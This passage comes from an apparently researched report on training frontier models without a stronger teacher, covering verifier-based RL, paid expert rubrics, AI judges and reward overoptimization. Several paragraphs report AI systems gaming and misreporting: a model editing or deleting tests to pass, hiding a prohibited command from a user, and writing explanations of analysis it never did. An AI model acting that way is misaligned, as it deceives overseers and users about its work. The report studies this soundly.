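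*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), a post by a complexity theorist, gives the results. For an $n \times n$ table, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. OpenAI's proof has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since $n^c = \exp(c\log n)$, both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of $n$.

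Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP have formal versions. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines of Lean, alongside a 70-page paper. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher cited in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), thinks the proofs went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that, days earlier, Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean.

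Nobody had these proofs, so no teacher could have supplied them, but a program could check them. This doesn't show that training against a proof checker produced them. Anthropic credits its VP ≠ VNP proof to an internal research model, whose ability would also have come from pretraining and perhaps from a lot of computation spent on the problem. Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody has to check that the statement matches the conjecture.

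More direct evidence comes from a much smaller experiment in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that can prove a program meets its specification. At first, almost none of its attempts earned a meaningful reward, and the average reward on held-out problems was 0.022. After 430 steps of training, with eight attempts per prompt, the average was 0.581. Further training improved results on the training problems but not on the held-out ones, so the model had begun to overfit.

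### Reliability or new ability

Researchers disagree about whether training with a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. If it only improves reliability, a verifier can't fully replace a teacher that writes better answers, and a frontier developer can't use a verifier to get past the limits of its base model.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

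Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

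Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. But a model distilled from R1 outperformed its base model throughout the range they tested. This evidence suggests that a stronger teacher can add new solutions that a verifier can't, which would be a good argument for premise 2.

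Later work supports much of this. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from. It divided each improvement into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (being right more often once finished) and reach (solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus losses of the same kind). When the limit was tight, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they had more tokens. With enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers.

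However, all 20 starting models had already learned long reasoning by distillation, so they may have had less left to discover than a frontier base model. They are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

A small number of token choices can account for most of the improvement from RL training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% alone. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning with this guidance. But the guidance still had to come from a trained model, and the fixed rules they tried for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce the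 benefit.

### Evidence from longer runs and other starting points

Some longer training runs have given different results. Yang mentions a report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. *KARL* (2026) trained a model over three rounds to search for information. The trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to be conclusive, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed far more to overtake the trained ones.

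The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a single attempt, but the reinforcement learning stage slightly lowered pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised both measures. The usual practice of fine-tuning first may therefore have hidden some of what verifiers can add.

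*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes reconciling the two sides by looking at what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution common. If it has mastered every step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it the combination, provided it succeeds at least occasionally. If it lacks one of the steps, it probably needs other training first. Qu's experiments with three small models support the second case. Models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never produced a complete solution, while a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps made large gains possible.

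*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar result with chains of algebra problems. A model fine-tuned on chains of two learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning. Without that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

A model may also learn a combination of skills that its developer never showed it in training. In the number puzzle Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes removing from a model's training data every puzzle whose solution had the form $A/B + C$ or a longer version of it. Reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles still taught the model to use that form. The base model could write such expressions, but very rarely did so for the puzzles they solved, even with 512 times the training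 budget.

A small amount of teaching can help with problems the model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Across five models, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A frontier developer has no stronger model to write those solutions, but it would need only a few, and people or a long search by the model itself might provide them.

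The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind can't make progress if the model never produces a correct answer. In practice, though, training on easier problems can raise a model's chance of solving a harder one. Once the model occasionally solves the harder problem, that problem becomes usable for training. The base model's failures therefore don't set a permanent limit, although nobody has shown how far this process can go.

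Better reliability can also amount to a new ability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. A developer whose model can already do every step might gain more from making it more reliable than from a teacher with new ideas.

### Sparse marks and incomplete tests

A verifier usually marks only the whole answer, so GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in it. If a model makes one mistake at the end of a long solution, training also lowers the probability of the correct steps before it. Over many attempts, the useful steps should appear more often in successful answers than in failed ones, but generating that many attempts takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how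 the Chinese company ByteDance trained a 36-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems. When answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, each training step took about four hours on 256 graphics chips.

The mark can also be wrong. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists of positive numbers, a program that mishandles negative numbers will pass, and so will one that just returns the three expected outputs. GRPO raises the probability of these programs as much as that of a correct one. In mathematics, comparing final answers rewards a correct number even if the reasoning is invalid. Yue and colleagues checked the trained model's reasoning on six AIME problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for only four.

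More tests catch more errors, but someone has to write them. Proof checkers like Lean and Dafny miss less than tests do because they cover every case in the formal statement. They are practical only when someone can state the task formally, which is harder for designing a clear website or writing a useful business plan than for proving a theorem.

### Passing without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model that can edit its own test files might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. If only that attempt passes out of eight, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a real fix would have received. Training can therefore make a rare trick common, and a more capable model may find tricks that its developer didn't foresee.

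Frontier models sometimes try to pass the checks used in training without doing the requested task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of reinforcement learning. An earlier Claude model summarised the episodes, other Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the notable findings. The review found that Opus 5 sometimes edited or deleted tests in order to pass, and sometimes tried to satisfy the grading criteria it had inferred instead of doing the task. Anthropic had seen both behaviours in earlier models. It gives no rates for either, and found no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

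The concern for alignment is that a habit learned in training may continue in use. When Anthropic's staff were trying out a nearly final version of Opus 5, it opened a website using a command that its instructions prohibited, and didn't tell the user. Anthropic's readings of the network's internal activity suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see this, although it was not in training. The company saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The example is what one would expect if training had taught a model to think about graders, but a single example can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour.

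Developers can reduce the problem by storing tests where the model can't change them, hiding some tests and reading samples of the model's work. DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero because they tend to be exploited during large-scale reinforcement learning. It used rule-based checks, which were harder to fool but measured only what the rules covered.

### What no program checks

The clearest worrying pattern in Anthropic's review was confident answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support. In one case, Opus 5 was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube. In its private reasoning, it guessed B because the puzzle looked familiar, but its answer to the user described an analysis of the cube's edges that it hadn't done. A program that checked only the letter would reward this as much as an honest solution, and more than admitting that it didn't know.

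A developer can check one part of a model's honesty by asking how confident it is in its answers and comparing that with how often it is right. But a program can't easily check whether an explanation leaves out something important, or whether a model should refuse a request that could be harmless or dangerous. These questions require judgement from people, perhaps through rubrics, or from another model.

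DeepSeek's R1 got much of its reasoning ability from training with verifiers, but DeepSeek needed other sources of feedback to train its conduct. The earlier R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but neither fault affected its scores. For R1, the product version, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. It also trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

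### Tools that inform the model

A search engine or a code interpreter can help a model without grading its answers. The model reads the tool's output and can use it in the rest of its answer, whereas a verifier's grade goes to the training algorithm. The same program can do both. If a model's code divides by zero, an interpreter can show the model the error message so that it can fix the line, or it can report a failure to the training algorithm, which then makes similar code less likely.

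Tools and answer keys can replace different advantages of a teacher. Search can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as last week's election result, and an interpreter can do arithmetic that the model would get wrong, so both can improve answers without further training. Meta trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha. These tools can stay available when customers use the model, but an answer key usually can't, because customers' questions don't come with one.

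A misleading web page may spoil one answer, but a faulty verifier changes the model during training, so its mistakes can spread to many answers. A tool's error can spread the same way if the developer trains on the answers it spoiled.

Training with a verifier can also teach a model to check answers itself, so that it can do so later when no verifier is available. Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance had their model judge about 160,000 attempted programs and rewarded it when its verdict agreed with the unit tests, so the training needed no verdicts from a stronger model. The share of its approved programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. When they then trained this model to write programs, its accuracy reached about 38% and kept improving once they allowed longer answers. A model that had not been trained to judge programs levelled off at about 33%.

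## Paid human experts

ByteDance's model could learn to judge programs because unit tests showed when its verdicts were wrong. No such test exists for a marketing plan or a set of architectural drawings, so developers pay people who do that work professionally. These people don't have to be more capable than the model overall, because Premise 2 fails wherever a person can still do or judge one task better and teach the model to do the same.

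### From demonstrations to rubrics

In 2022 OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, chosen through a screening test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers for about 33,000. At first they also had to invent prompts, because customers rarely typed instructions into a model that only continued text. After the training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The contractors thus supplied the kind of behavior that academics later copied from OpenAI's chatbots.

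凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature with interviews of more than 30 data workers, describes a growing worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings like these were good at sounding clever but too unreliable for serious use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can test code. Developers therefore started paying professionals to write something like tests for other fields.

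Paid experts usually produce a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For a memo on whether a tenant can end a lease early, a lawyer might give four points for finding the relevant clause, three for the right notice period, two for noticing a missing signature and one for brevity. A judge model then checks the memo against each item. A memo that gets only the clause and the notice period right earns 7 out of 10, and that score is the reward in reinforcement learning.

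Workers also write ideal answers, known as golden outputs, and sometimes write out every step that led to one, in the style of a chatbot's private reasoning. Others write "stumpers", requests that the current model gets wrong, because some developers want rubrics only for tasks their model can't yet do. One retail specialist spent hours trying to make models get requests for an inventory dashboard wrong.

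In the most elaborate projects, a team of bankers or consultants acts out the work of an invented company and produces a hundred or more emails, slides and forecasts. A second team then sets tasks for a model to carry out using those files. In one project, the invented company was a mining company considering a move into data centres. Developers also buy imitation versions of websites and office software, in which a model can click, type and make mistakes without affecting anyone. They call both the simulated companies and the imitation software "environments".

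### Who does the work, and for how much

Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, began in 2023 as a recruiter of engineers. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Mercor says its network includes more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but 凤凰网 reports that only about 30,000 work in a given week. The experts include private detectives, chefs and wildlife scientists, and one recent advertisement sought an expert in the humour of North American teenagers. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, though he benefits if investors believe this.

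The job board AITraining.jobs collected 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms. On 5 December 2026 the median was $50 an hour and the typical range was $35 to $150, according to its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows that within law, medicine and finance, one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24. Advertised rates don't always last. One Mercor worker got a harder version of an earlier job at $8 an hour less, and Wilkins's *Short Changed* reports that companies like Mercor have ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at lower pay.

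The firmest figure for what developers spend comes from a financial document that The Information obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors. At $50 an hour, the contractors' share would buy roughly eight million hours in six months, the equivalent of nearly 8,000 full-time employees.

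Figures for the whole industry are much less reliable. *Feeding the machine* puts developers' spending on training data at more than $10 billion in 2025, a rough estimate from unnamed investors and insiders. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that the company was spending tens of millions a year and would spend three to five times as much in 2026, which would still be under half a billion. Both 2026 figures are lower than Anthropic's 2025 spending on computation for research and training, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at $4.1 billion, also based on The Information's reporting.

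### Where people still do better

This money buys more than opinions if professionals still do some work better than frontier models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* with 240 freelance projects, such as video production, architecture and game development. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept each AI agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

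Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. This is very fast progress, but Fable 5.2's score means that the professional's version was still the better example to learn from on nearly 59% of the projects.

Many of the failures in 2025 were crude. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and drawings of a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Better models make fewer such mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, so its weaknesses are harder to describe. This makes rubrics more difficult to write, because it is much harder to specify what makes a competent video dull than to require that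 it last eight minutes.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own employees' work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would have been poor substitutes for the human graders.

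An example from the previous month's round shows what a person can add. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The researchers had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Epoch removes tasks once models master them, so its results somewhat understate how much of its work models can do.

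A long project depends on many things the client never writes down, such as which chart the board will find confusing or what looks tacky in that industry. Professionals learn these things from years of complaints and revisions, few of which end up in a model's pretraining text. They can also watch the video before sending it. Whether a proof is correct, however, depends only on what is on the page. A model can try thousands of approaches, draw on more of the literature than any mathematician has read, and check every attempt with a proof checker such as Lean. People can't demonstrate a solution to an unsolved problem, and they would be slower than Lean at checking the failed attempts and more likely to miss an error.

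An expert's value as a teacher depends less on the length of the work than on whether the standard for success is written down. The same expert may be a good teacher on a forty-hour project and useless on a proof that takes the model an afternoon.

### The price of a label

Suppose a developer wants 33,000 comparisons between substantial pieces of work, matching the number of prompts InstructGPT had. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators took an average of 17.4 minutes to compare two agents' versions of a project. At $50 an hour, an evaluator would earn $14.50 per comparison, and the developer would pay about $22 if the supplier passes on two-thirds of its fee. If Fable 5.2 made the comparisons instead, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 2,000 for each, it would cost 24 cents per comparison at Anthropic's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

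| Judge | Cost of one comparison | Cost of 33,000 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at $50 an hour | $22 | $718,000 | 6 weeks for 40 people |
| Majority of three such experts | $65 | $2.2 million | 18 weeks for 40 people |
| One attorney at $400 an hour | $174 | $5.7 million | 6 weeks for 40 people |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.24 | $7,900 | Under a day, with many copies running at once |

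Short chatbot answers would take people far less time, and the developer of Fable 5.2 would pay less than the public price. But the ratio between the first row and the last is about 90 to one, so it would still be large even if the assumptions were quite wrong. The delay may matter more than the money, because after six weeks of training the model no longer makes some of the mistakes that the experts spent those weeks marking.

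This is one reason developers prefer to buy rubrics and environments, which they can reuse, rather than individual verdicts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business, most of them unnamed, and heard that a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. In the Remote Labor Index, a pass-or-fail verdict took an average of 11.4 minutes. At that rate, judging 128 attempts would take an expert about 24 hours and cost about $1,800. A $1,000 task with an automatic grader is cheaper after one such batch, and grading the next batch needs no new human work.

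Environments spread the cost further because a single copy of a website can support hundreds of tasks. A copy costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. A developer can use the same tasks to test models or to collect successful attempts for fine-tuning. However, one interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

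Reusing a rubric also repeats any mistake in it. Mechanize, a company cited by Barber and Denain, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money on computation than it cost to make. Interviewees said a grader needs many rounds of checking before it resists reward hacking. Rubrics also miss some qualities. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

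### Compared with a teacher model

Paid experts can supply most of what a stronger model would, but in different amounts and at different prices.

| Advantage | Stronger teacher model | Paid experts |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Plentiful, wherever it beats the student | Scarce, and only where people still beat the student |
| Token-by-token feedback | Probabilities for every token | Comments on a few steps |
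| A better judge | Reliable on work it could do itself | Strong on craft and clients' needs, weak on advanced technical work |
| Trained-in conduct | Copies another developer's choices | Lets the developer make its own choices |
| Low cost | Cents per verdict | Dollars, or hundreds of dollars |

Human experts fall furthest short of a stronger teacher model in token-by-token feedback, because no person can assign probabilities to 100,000 possible tokens at every position in an answer. But a developer can turn an expert's comment into such feedback by self-distillation, as Cursor does with its hints, if the model understands the comment well enough to use it.

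Human experts also provide evidence that a task is possible, as a stronger teacher usually would. When a model fails at a freelance project, its developer knows that a person finished it with the same brief and files, and how many hours it took. That doesn't prove a language model can do the project, but it rules out the possibility that the task is broken. For the same reason, when a model never succeeds at a task, some developers ask a second expert to solve it blind.

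### When experts disagree or use AI

Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index agreed on 94.4% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but this isn't strong evidence that experts share a standard, because the agents nearly always failed. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The comparisons between agents are more informative. When evaluators could choose one agent, the other or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random guessing, and chose opposite agents only 5.9% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the pass-or-fail verdicts to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

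Taking a majority vote helps if the disagreement is mere error. Three independent experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. It doesn't help if they want different things. Suppose 70% of verdicts favour answer A over answer B. With the usual assumption that A wins with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, the reward model learns

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

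A reward model learns the same gap between A and B whether every expert found the choice difficult and leaned slightly towards A, or 70% were certain of A and 30% were certain of B. In the second case, training towards A overrides a firm minority, and the reward model contains no record of that minority.

Some experts also get their answers from the kind of system they are supposed to teach. The retail specialist with the dashboards had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder, and had another chatbot check that the result didn't sound like AI. Data suppliers strictly forbid this, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that stopping contractors from relying on language models is part of the "grunt work" of quality control. No source reports how often this happens,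 so it could be anything from a minor problem to a serious flaw in the data.

How much a worker's use of a chatbot matters depends on what the worker is making. A question meant to stump the developer's model is still useful if a chatbot helped write it, since the developer can confirm that its model fails. Chatbot use is a bigger problem for a golden output, an example answer for the model to learn from, because the developer may pay a professional's rate for the work of a model weaker than its own. It could also distill a rival's chatbot without knowing it.

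### Whose judgement counts

On one view, people are the proper source of values however capable models become, so a developer whose model outperformed people at every task would still have a reason to ask them how it should behave. Being good at a task doesn't give a model the authority to decide what the task is for. An architect knows far more about buildings than most families do, but she still has to ask a family how they want to live. Even if she learned to predict their answers perfectly, her predictions would be right only because they matched what the family wanted. Similarly, a capable model might take over nearly all the labelling by predicting people's verdicts, but the developer would still need some real verdicts to check its predictions.

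These people are mostly contractors, which limits whose preferences the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mainly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values more broadly. New labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original 40, so the model hadn't just learned the first group's quirks. But the new labellers had taken the same sort of job with the same company, and Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on wider groups of users and on questions that divide people.

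Hiring experts does not give developers a stronger teacher on questions of value. A tax lawyer knows more than most people about tax law, but has no better claim than anyone else to decide how a chatbot should talk about religion. A former journalist who worked for Mercor had to rate whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate in conversations that mostly seemed to come from Malaysian and Vietnamese users practising English, without knowing which company would use her ratings. Workers like her also apply criteria that someone else has set, often under time pressure, so their ratings partly reflect the customer's policy rather than their own judgement.

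Developers could pay specialists to settle matters of fact and craft, and ask a much broader sample of the public about values. That would answer the complaint about who gets asked, but it would also bring in more of the firm disagreements that a single score hides. Someone would have to decide how to handle those disagreements. If the developer pools the answers and fits one reward model, the model will favor the more common view by default.

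## Judging a model when no better model is available

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about five million attempts at problems during training, and programs marked them. No company could pay people to read five million essays or pieces of advice, so training a model on such work at that scale requires another model as the judge. A judge stronger than the student can catch errors that the student misses, but a frontier developer has no stronger judge for its best model. For alignment, catching these errors is the most important advantage of a stronger teacher, because a fault that the judge misses can earn a high score and become more common.

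### When judging is easier than answering

Many tasks are at least somewhat easier to check than to solve. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but only a minute to check that 89 × 97 works. A judge doesn't have to be right every time. If it picks the better answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, a reward model trained on thousands of its verdicts can still learn what the better answers have in common.

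Some work is harder to check than to produce. A programmer can add a security flaw to a large program in a minute, but a reviewer may need days to find it because it could be on any line. Checking is also no easier than producing when the mistake comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. If a model wrongly treats two medicines as safe to take together, a thousand identical copies will approve its advice to combine them.

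### Judges no stronger than the student

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested judges of different sizes from Google's PaLM 2 family. The judge read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, wrote out its reasoning, and gave the probability that each summary was better. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because the judges, especially the small ones, tended to favour a summary for its position. They trained a reward model on the verdicts and used it to train the smallest PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning. People then compared that model's summaries with those it wrote before reinforcement learning.

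| Source of the verdicts | How often people preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| People | 73% |
| Largest PaLM 2 | 71% |
| Smallest PaLM 2, the same size as the student | 68% |
| Smallest PaLM 2, scoring each summary directly during training | 74% |

The difference between 71% and 68% was not statistically significant, even though the large judge agreed with people's preferences on 78.0% of pairs and the small one on only 62.7%. Many of the small judge's mistakes must therefore have done little harm.

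In the summary experiment, the judge and student were the same size but had been fine-tuned differently. In a second experiment, on helpful conversation, both started from the same checkpoint, and people preferred the trained model 66% of the time. This is direct evidence against premise 2.

Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, found that preferences added little or nothing when GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the verdicts. The student's starting point may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' student had learned to summarise from Reddit users, and people preferred the final model's summaries to those users' about 80% of the time, so the student had a lot of room to improve. Summaries are also unusually easy to judge, because everything the judge needs is in the post.

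Reasoning before giving a verdict makes a judge more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as correct and trained judges with 8 billion parameters to reproduce them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect, a judge that reasoned for 43 tokens on average scored 79.9, one that used 200 scored 86.0, and one that used 982 scored 89.3. A developer can therefore improve a judge by giving it more computation, just as it can improve a teacher that writes answers.

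### Feedback that the student doesn't use

A judge can also explain what is wrong with an answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten attempts at each problem, with feedback after every wrong answer. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- comments written by the same model after it had seen the correct answer, and a full solution if there was one
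- comments written by a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, from the same information

The comments were not supposed to reveal the answer, and the researchers masked it if it slipped through.

Results improved with each successive kind of feedback. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with the stronger model's comments, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement, or eight more of the 30 problems. Because both commenting models had the same information, the stronger one's advantage must have come from better explanations. This gives premise 2 some support. The experiment also helped the self-commenting model more than real use would, since a developer working on an unsolved problem has no correct answer to show it.

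Even the best feedback left many errors uncorrected. On the AIME, the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. The researchers had another model sort the remaining errors for two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the test and version, 63% to 100% of those errors were cases where the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude hadn't acted on it. On multiple-choice questions, a model that knows which choices are wrong can find the answer by elimination, but the models often returned to a choice they had already tried. Discarding repeated answers helped but didn't close the gap.

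Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why the models didn't use all the feedback. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained it. The models only read the feedback, and training on it might work better. But the results suggest that even a developer with a stronger judge would lose part of the judge's value, because the student wouldn't use all the feedback it received.

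### Training against an imperfect judge

A judge may be accurate on ordinary answers but much less accurate on answers from a model trained to score well with it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised a language model against each one. The small judge's score rose throughout, while true quality rose at first and then fell.

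Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The researchers found that true quality $R$ closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the judge's faults take over. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$ the whole improvement is gone. Halving $\beta$ would double both the height of the peak and the distance to it.

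Larger judges allowed higher peaks. For best-of-n sampling, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed roughly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count, while for reinforcement learning the researchers could keep $\alpha$ fixed and account for judge size with $\beta$ alone. Judges of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

A student with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the judge no more. This is mildly encouraging for a developer whose students grow while its judge stays the same, though both students are tiny by current standards.

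Gao and colleagues could see where answer quality peaked because they had a better judge to compare with. A frontier developer sees only a rising score, so it has to either stop early or have people check samples to find out whether the answers are still improving.

Removing the separate judge doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the student directly on preferences. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

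Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and trained judges with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence from the original model, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

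$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. If the formula held exactly, going from 600 expert comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 40%, while the cost, at $22 per comparison, would rise from about $13,000 to $6.6 million. Buying more comparisons is therefore an expensive way to compensate for not having a better judge.

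### When the student deceives a stronger judge

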